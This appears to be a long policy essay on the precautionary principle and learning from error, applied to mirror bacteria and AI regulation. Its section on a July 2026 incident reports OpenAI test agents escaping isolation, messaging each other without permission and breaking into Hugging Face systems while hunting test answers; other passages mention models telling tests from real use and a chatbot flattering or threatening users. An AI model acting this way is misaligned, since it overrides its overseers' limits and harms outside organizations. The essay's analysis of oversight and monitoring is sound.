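If wrongly restricting a technology and wrongly allowing it would do equal damage, a government should act only when harm is more likely than not. If wrongly allowing it would do 99 times as much damage, the government should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. The threshold is also lower for a measure that imposes little burden, such as a duty to report accidents, than for a ban on something useful.

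The formula still requires a value for p, but for an unprecedented risk there may be only a wide range of estimates. If the range is 0.1% to 10% and the threshold is 1%, the formula can't be used to decide whether to act. People who favour a catastrophe version want a rule for exactly these cases.

### Does the catastrophe version escape?

Sunstein himself supports a limited principle against catastrophes. He argues that when nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Applied to every decision, maximin would be far too cautious, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees,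 and face other options that could have unacceptable results. He takes these conditions from John Rawls and adds that the unacceptable results must be realistic possibilities.

The last condition, a realistic mechanism, matters because merely possible catastrophes are too easy to invent. The philosopher Neil Manson made this point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If an imaginable catastrophe were enough to justify cutting greenhouse gas emissions, someone could answer that the cuts might wreck the economy and lead to a nuclear war. The precautionary principle would then forbid the cuts as well. Requiring a realistic mechanism rules out most such scenarios, although people will still disagree about which mechanisms are realistic.

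Sunstein's objection therefore does not apply to the catastrophe version when only one option has a realistic catastrophic outcome and giving up that option would mean losing fairly little. The objection still applies when both options could end in catastrophe. A government considering whether to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, may face one disaster if it acts and another if it does not.

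Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because a government can usually lift a restriction later but may be unable to undo harm. Suppose a technology brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and does 100 units of harm if it is not, and the chance that it is harmful is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Now suppose a year's delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, but research during that year will reveal whether the technology is harmful. The developer would then release it only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. If the research reveals nothing and the developer releases the technology anyway, the expected value falls to 3.55, so the delay in this example is worthwhile only if someone learns something from it.

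### How often have warnings been right?

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies on environmental and health hazards, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. In most of the cases, somebody gave an early warning and governments did too little. For example, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to a rare cancer was already widely accepted, instead of 1993.

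Every case in the first volume was a missed warning. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. To fill this gap, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms, which they reported in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner published a later account, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's second volume.

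Only four of the 88 met their definition of a regulatory false alarm. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms on which no regulator had acted, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers. The four false alarms were:

- **Corn blight.** In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than in the previous year.
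- **Saccharin.** The United States required a warning label on this sweetener in 1977, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators became reluctant in the late 1960s to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food, and they approved no further uses until the 1980s. Reviews then found irradiated food safe to eat.
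- **Swine flu.** In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.

The swine flu programme is the most instructive of these because the precaution itself did harm. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey had caught a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials rejected the idea in private because they feared distribution would take too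 long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their count does not show how often precaution goes wrong. It does show that critics have listed many real dangers as baseless scares. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it had led to regulation and there was "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected harm did not exist. This excluded all the unsettled cases, although none of them was a confirmed danger either. If only the four false alarms and the 29 or so real risks are counted, about one case in eight was a false alarm.

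In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of checking the record but objected that Hansen and colleagues had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. An article on the Cambridge Network website adds that the judgement of "high confidence" was subjective. The definition also excludes some harmful alarms. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study suggested a link to autism, but this alarm does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

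Neither set of cases is a fair sample of warnings. The first volume of *Late Lessons* selected warnings that had proved right, while most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by critics of regulation. A proper estimate would require following every warning that scientists gave in, say, 1970 to see what happened. Even that would miss much of the benefit lost to precaution, because there is no record of the useful products that nobody developed.

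### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria pose an unprecedented risk that fits the catastrophe version unusually well. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have already made some mirror-image proteins and genetic molecules.

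In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a warning from 38 scientists, who also released a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognize and break down microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. It might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. If it spread in the wild, it might be impossible to remove.

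The scientists thought building such an organism would take at least another decade. They nevertheless recommended that nobody create one, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support work towards that goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. Biologists had called for restraint before, notably when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but they already had the technique by then.

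The proposal not to create mirror bacteria meets Gardiner's conditions. The route to catastrophe is detailed enough for specialists to check, nobody can reliably estimate its probability, and society would lose little by giving up the organism. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Sunstein's objection has little force here because not creating mirror bacteria has no obvious catastrophic outcome.

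Scientists still have to decide where to stop. Some want to rule out building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, because it would be a large step towards a mirror organism. Others want one because it would make research and drug production much easier. They are at least having this argument before any company has a product to defend. They can also test parts of the danger, such as how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, without building anything that can reproduce.

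### The evidence dilemma in AI

AI policymakers are acting much later, when the technology is already in wide use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says they face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend particular policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers.

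Some governments have acted early, for example, by applying stricter requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, so the computing power used in training has become a worse guide to what a model can do.

Waiting does not necessarily produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. Developers also keep much of what they know private, and laws often take years to pass while models improve from month to month.

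In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They followed something close to the strong precautionary principle, since they treated a failure to show safety as a reason to act. The randomized trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit to novices, but its results were too uncertain to show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

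An earlier precaution looks more like a mistake. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was short and did little harm, but critics of precaution can fairly say that AI developers have misjudged dangers before.

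### Who gains from a demand for evidence?

Some politicians, investors and academics have argued for waiting. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should change existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a more moderate position. They accepted that governments might need to act, but wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments committed to far-reaching measures.

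There are good arguments for this position. A law written for an imagined danger may miss the real one, and officials rarely repeal a law just because its original justification has weakened. Compliance also costs small developers proportionally more than large ones, so an early mistake could leave a few companies with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimate limits on freedom also supports this position.

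Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that a high standard of proof makes policymakers more likely to act on the risks that are easiest to study. Researchers can measure openly offensive answers more easily than subtle bias, and they have no data on disasters that have never happened. Companies also control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a full account of what had gone wrong.

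Companies may even have a reason not to create evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns employees against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. If companies follow this advice, a government that relies on them to document a serious risk may take a long time to act.

They also compare demands for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony about smoking next to a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. And they found that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Both points are reasons to check who is asking for evidence. But the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because strong evidence that smoking caused cancer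 already existed by 1965. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is much weaker, so a person can sincerely ask for more.

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule will produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had enacted 14 at least in part, while the United States and the United Kingdom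 each had one, a government AI institute.

Critics worry that these rules would burden companies and lead to stricter ones. The paper responds that large developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers they were needed. It adds that a democracy should not avoid information. This response is convincing for incident reports but less so for outside assessments, which could delay a release or expose trade secrets.

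The two sides have moved closer together. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers broadly agree, also calls for policymakers to set up reporting systems that produce evidence. The main disagreement now is about what to do if a catastrophe could happen before there is clear evidence of the risk. Reports of small accidents would help a regulator improve its rules over several years, but they would be of little use if the first clear evidence was the catastrophe itself.

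### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, and former White House officials as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

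The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong precautionary principle does, but only for one potentially catastrophic technology. Under the second, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every expert thought it safe, perhaps because people did not want machines to replace them. Drug companies do not need this kind of public permission, but a new drug does not change everyone's life at once.

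AI is a harder case than mirror life. General-purpose AI improves gradually, so a company might pass a dangerous threshold without knowing it, whereas a mirror bacterium is either alive or not. Mirror bacteria also have almost no commercial backers, while AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Gardiner's condition that the lost gains matter little also fails for people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes, and for them a prohibition carries grave risks.

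Requiring consensus before lifting a temporary prohibition could make it permanent. Prominent researchers still disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and if some of them will never agree, the condition cannot be met. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that this much expert disagreement about whether a technology will kill everyone is a good reason not to allow it. To make the condition workable, a government would have to specify in advance what evidence would count and who would judge it. The burden of proof is also in dispute in current AI bills.

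Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*TIME*, 2026) that governments should not wait for agreement before acting. He puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, and expects decisions over the next two to ten years to settle the outcome. This rough estimate reflects several basic disputes about AI that remain open, and he does not expect researchers to resolve them before it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now, which goes further than the slowdown Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for three weeks earlier (*Not AI doom*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

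The case for a pause does not depend on a 50% probability of catastrophe, which unresolved disputes by themselves would not establish. At a probability of 5%, an effective restriction is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as losing the benefits, and most people would rate human extinction far worse than a delay of some years. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosophical essay from January 2026, argues that people who dismiss AI risk seldom make clear whether they believe the probability is negligible or believe that society should ignore the risk even when the probability is not negligible. The two positions need different defences.

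Critics of a pause have better grounds for doubting that it would work. If only the more careful companies stopped, less careful ones might take the lead, and catastrophe could become more likely. The benefits lost during a pause also matter, though supporters reply that people have barely begun to use the abilities of existing models, so much of the benefit would arrive even if nobody trained new ones.

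A pause would also have to produce knowledge. Researchers could use it to study existing models, test ways of supervising them and look for mathematical limits on what those methods can achieve. None of this would directly show how a system smarter than its supervisors behaves, the question experts disagree about most. Irving predicts that these disputes will still be unresolved when it is too late to act. That is a reason to stop early, but it also makes it harder to say what evidence would justify starting again.

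## Can a society learn from its mistakes with a powerful technology?

A government that cannot prove a technology safe, and does not want to ban it, can allow it and correct mistakes as they appear. People have managed most technologies this way. It works only if they notice a mistake while they can still correct it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded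 petrol. Now everyone knows about the harms, but whole cities depend on the car.

Collingridge called the two halves of the problem the prediction horn and the control horn. Control gets harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Expectations can also make a technology harder to control. For example, energy planners may forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers then use the extra electricity, which makes the forecast seem right.

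In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competing firms or countries may race to improve one design and stop exploring alternatives. Experts may also defend a technology because the organizations that pay them are committed to it. In the 1930s, one expert on lead was so influential that his mistaken threshold for safe exposure became the accepted one.

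The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that societies have done better when they understood how a harm would come about, even if the technology was new.

### Keeping mistakes cheap

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct at little cost, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, the Space Shuttle and giant irrigation schemes. A country that builds ten small power stations one after another can change the design if the first disappoints, while a country that builds one enormous station may not discover the flaw until it has spent all the money.

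His advice can be turned into a checklist:

- **Detection:** How soon would somebody notice a mistake?
- **Damage:** How much harm would it do before then, and could anyone undo it?
- **Correction:** How long would a remedy take, and what would it cost?
- **Alternatives:** Could people switch to something else?
- **Criticism:** Can people with no stake in the technology examine it and be heard?

A product that spreads quickly needs much faster detection of flaws than one that spreads slowly. Suppose a product starts with a million users and the number doubles every three months. If the company fixes a flaw after three months, the product will have two million users by then. If the fix takes two years, it will have 256 million.

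Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to buy without some idea of which mistakes are coming. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He also points out that people who knew nothing about the future would have no reason to prefer a flexible design to any other. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge flexibility from the technology itself. That is partly right, since a planner can see that a dam takes ten years to build without knowing what will go wrong with it. But this does not show whether flexibility is worth its price. Croy's own recommendation, which is more modest and easier to defend, is that when several versions of a technology are under development, at least some should be easy to correct.

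Collingridge also wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to identify those groups or how to give them real influence.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further than Collingridge and argued that attempts to prevent harm often make people less safe. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually under central control, for example by banning a drug. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear, for example by having an industry that can develop drugs for new diseases.

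Suppose a society can imagine 100 equally plausible dangers, only one of which is real. Each costs 1 unit to prevent, and the real one would do 20 units of damage. Preventing all of them costs 100 units, while waiting and repairing the damage costs 20. The society that waits has 80 units left for hospitals, research and other things that help with dangers nobody imagined.

Wildavsky thought anticipation was better only if people knew what the danger was, when it would arrive, how to prevent it and how much prevention it needed, and then did what was required. These conditions hold for some familiar dangers, such as measles, but rarely for a new technology.

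The first serious internet worm fits his argument. In 1988, a graduate student accidentally released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It stopped about 10% of the early internet within 24 hours, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026). Nobody had planned for such an event, but it led to the first computer emergency response team. The damage was temporary, and the people responsible for the network learned from it.

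The example with 100 dangers gives the opposite result if the one real danger would destroy the society. Wildavsky accepted that governments should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had argued that people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. Wildavsky also drew on how plants and animals cope with danger, but this is a poor model for public policy because a species can adapt to a threat while many of its members die.

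### Limiting the worst case first

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse accepted that people learn mainly from error, but doubted that ordinary trial and error was safe enough for some technologies. They argued that a single error may affect billions of people, or may be irreversible, as when waste contaminates underground water that takes centuries to recover. Evidence of harm may also arrive too late. Convincing proof of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and proof about lead and asbestos took longer.

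They studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had failed. Instead they found the elements of a sensible strategy, though no agency had used it completely:

1. Put protections in place that limit the damage if something goes wrong.
2. Start from pessimistic assumptions, and relax them as knowledge improves.
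3. Test for dangers deliberately, on a small scale, instead of waiting for experience to reveal them.
4. Set priorities, because nobody can investigate everything. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals.
5. Learn actively from the mistakes that still occur.

Three Mile Island shows the value of the first step. Managers, maintenance staff, operators and designers all made errors, and the reactor partly melted. Yet the average radiation dose to people within 50 miles was less than 1% of what they received from natural sources in a year. The thick building around the reactor could protect people whether or not anyone had predicted that sequence of errors.

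Morone and Woodhouse wrote their book to explain why these technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some harms had yet to appear. The greenhouse effect has since become the clearest failure among their five cases. Scientists had identified the danger by 1988, but global emissions have risen greatly since then, which shows that a government can have a good strategy for learning and still not act on what it learns.

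### Are some accidents unavoidable?

After studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of learning would prevent serious accidents in certain systems. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one event quickly triggers the next, with little slack in which to intervene. A nuclear power station has both features. A university has complex interactions but plenty of slack, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

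Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, metal plates added to a reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, causing part of the fuel to melt. Perrow also argued that complex interactions require operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict obedience to procedures. He thought no organization could do both well, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

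At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to do what Perrow considered impossible. These included air traffic control centres, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land on a short, crowded deck, sometimes at night, and many of the crew are very young and soon move on. Yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers found that the crew normally followed the chain of command, but in busy periods decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The crew trained constantly, checked one another's work, and rewarded people who reported their own mistakes.

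Each side's evidence has a weakness. Perrow worked mainly from accidents, and with hindsight almost any accident can look like the product of a complex system. The Berkeley group chose organizations because of their good records, so it could not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Aircraft carriers also have large budgets and can practise the same operation thousands of times, which few organizations managing a new technology can do. John Downer attributes the safety of airliners to decades of learning on stable designs, which suggests that such practice matters a great deal.

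In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to test both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He expected the evidence to favour the Berkeley group, because no accident had ever led to a nuclear explosion. But the archives contained a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear that he had mistaken for an intruder climbing a fence. This set off an alarm that was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. A defender of the Berkeley group can reply that people stopped the aircraft in time.

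The dispute is hard to settle because the theories make similar predictions. Perrow said that accidents were inevitable, not that they would be frequent, so decades without one are compatible with his view. When a well-run organization has an accident, the other side can say that its habits had slipped. A fair test would require rating many organizations in advance and then waiting for accidents. But if each site averages one accident per 1,000 years, following 50 sites for 20 years would produce one accident on average, far too few for a comparison. An operator can apply both theories by adopting the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew, building in slack, and simplifying the system where possible. The theories conflict most when a government must decide whether to allow the system at all.

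### Treating a new technology as an experiment

If people can discover some effects of a technology only by using it, then introducing it is an experiment on society. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that it should therefore meet ethical standards like those for medical research. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions, many of which match advice from Collingridge or from Morone and Woodhouse. These require that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and that the people in charge contain the risks, monitor the effects, expand the experiment gradually, avoid becoming locked in, and be able and willing to stop.

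Other conditions concern the people in the experiment, who should know that they are part of it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and nobody should bear the dangers while others receive the benefits. Trial and error can meet Wildavsky's requirements without meeting any of these conditions.

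The right to withdraw is the hardest to apply to AI. A patient can leave a drug trial, but someone who never uses a chatbot may still lose a job to one or receive a fraudulent message that one wrote. For such effects, approval by an elected government has to replace individual consent.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), an American law article, proposes letting agencies temporarily suspend a risky new technology while they organize experiments on its dangers. Agencies usually need a lot of information before they may regulate, and while they wait for it, a young industry can become powerful enough to resist them. The proposal addresses both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, if small experiments can reveal the danger in question.

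### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most influential recent case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. In their view, this leaves time to correct mistakes. A company would give an AI system important responsibilities only after the system had proved reliable in less important ones, and would shut down and redesign a system that behaved dangerously.

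Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm in general rather than restrict powerful AI to a few organizations. If safety depends on a few companies guarding their models, one theft or leak could defeat it. Measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government should help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously support open models and competition, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want policymakers to be ready to change course if such an AI becomes a realistic prospect.

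They have since refined the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Criminals can misuse a new capability immediately, they note, while its benefits are delayed by slow adoption. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. But they estimate that restricting access to the best models would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and urge governments to use that time to build defences. They admit that governments have so far invested little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

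In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization in November that will try to measure progress towards such self-improvement. They still expect institutions to limit the pace of change, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

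Critics reply that past technologies are a poor guide. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the effects of AI could be gradual at first and still not follow the pattern of earlier inventions. The more basic objection is that some errors would leave nobody able to correct them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP, in a report published by Gulf News, that a superintelligent system might kill people in ways they could not foresee, just as chimpanzees could not list all the ways humans might wipe them out. He did not think existing systems could do this. Wildavsky's strategy requires people to survive the error, so the dispute is over whether AI could cause such a disaster before developers had learned from smaller failures how to prevent it.

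### The July 2026 incident

One such smaller failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human told them to do this. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

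| Date | What happened | What people understood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know how significant this is |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that the agents caused, repairs the affected service and lets testing resume | It does not realize that the agents have been escaping their isolation |
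| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | It does not know whose AI was responsible |
| 19–21 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and the company discloses its role | Both companies now know the source |

The agents took some private data and many passwords and access keys, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. By Collingridge's standards, this mistake did fairly little damage, and Hugging Face noticed it within days.

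The weeks before the attack are less encouraging. OpenAI had warnings in May and early July, and after the second it repaired the damaged service without discovering the underlying problem. What one team knew did not reach the people who could stop the tests, a failure that the researchers who studied aircraft carriers would recognize. Perrow's theory also fits. OpenAI had designed most of the agents to work separately, but they found unplanned ways to cooperate and acted faster than people could follow. But some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

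OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all tests where sufficiently capable models can use tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. The company also paused some training. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts.

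Other organizations could learn from the incident only because the companies published what they knew. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had called for more detail "so we can learn from it". At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had reached more outside organizations than it had first said, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In August, the company published a technical report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

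Further cases came to light. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a mistake in its set-up had let models reach the public internet during another test. Problems at two organizations suggest that others should check their own tests. The publicity may also have served OpenAI's interests. Lawfare observes that the break-in demonstrated what OpenAI's models could do, and that neither company responded by calling for regulation.

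Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that Hugging Face defended itself and that it and OpenAI both improved their defences afterwards. But nobody had decided that the models were reliable enough to work on Hugging Face's systems. The models gained access on their own, during a test that OpenAI was using to decide which safeguards they needed. A company therefore cannot assume that a model will stay within its assigned role while the company is still testing its reliability. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

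### How correctable is AI?

The answers to Collingridge's questions depend heavily on whether a developer keeps a model on its own servers or publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | The developer can monitor use, but may miss slow or subtle harms | Many outsiders can study the model, but nobody can see all its uses |
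| **Damage** | The developer can block users or remove features | Each person who runs a copy decides which limits to keep |
| **Correction** | The developer can withdraw the model within hours or days | The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall existing copies |
| **Alternatives** | Customers depend on the developer's prices and decisions | Users can keep a version they trust |
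| **Criticism** | Outsiders need the developer's permission to look inside | Anyone can examine the model |

In April 2025, OpenAI showed how easy a recall can be when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the new version flattered users excessively. Releasing open weights is much closer to the irreversible decisions that Collingridge advised against. Yet open models also make society more resilient. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead ran a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led more than 40 companies and other organizations to form an alliance for open security tools, though it describes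 the alliance as mainly a lobbying effort.

Dependence on an AI model makes mistakes harder to correct, even when the developer can withdraw the model instantly. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model little more than a year old, and so many users objected that it restored access for paying customers almost immediately. A hospital or bank that has rebuilt its procedures around AI would find a sudden withdrawal much more disruptive, and a regulator would hesitate to order one. Companies can limit the disruption by making sure they can switch to another model or do the work without AI, and by practising the change before they need it.

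Rapid releases reduce the time available for learning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists new models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released by mid-November 2026. If a harm takes six months to appear and a company releases a model every two months, three more models may have the same flaw before anyone notices it. Competition between countries adds to the pressure, and Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that states which treat AI as a contest also learn less from one another's rules. Developers can still stop in time when a test reveals the problem. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as intended.

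Following Morone and Woodhouse's strategy might mean releasing a powerful model in stages. The developer would first run it on its own servers for a limited number of users, and publish the weights later, if at all. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that others will match the model's abilities within months, the delay would give defenders time to repair important software, but not enough time to discover a harm that, like DDT's, takes 25 years to prove.

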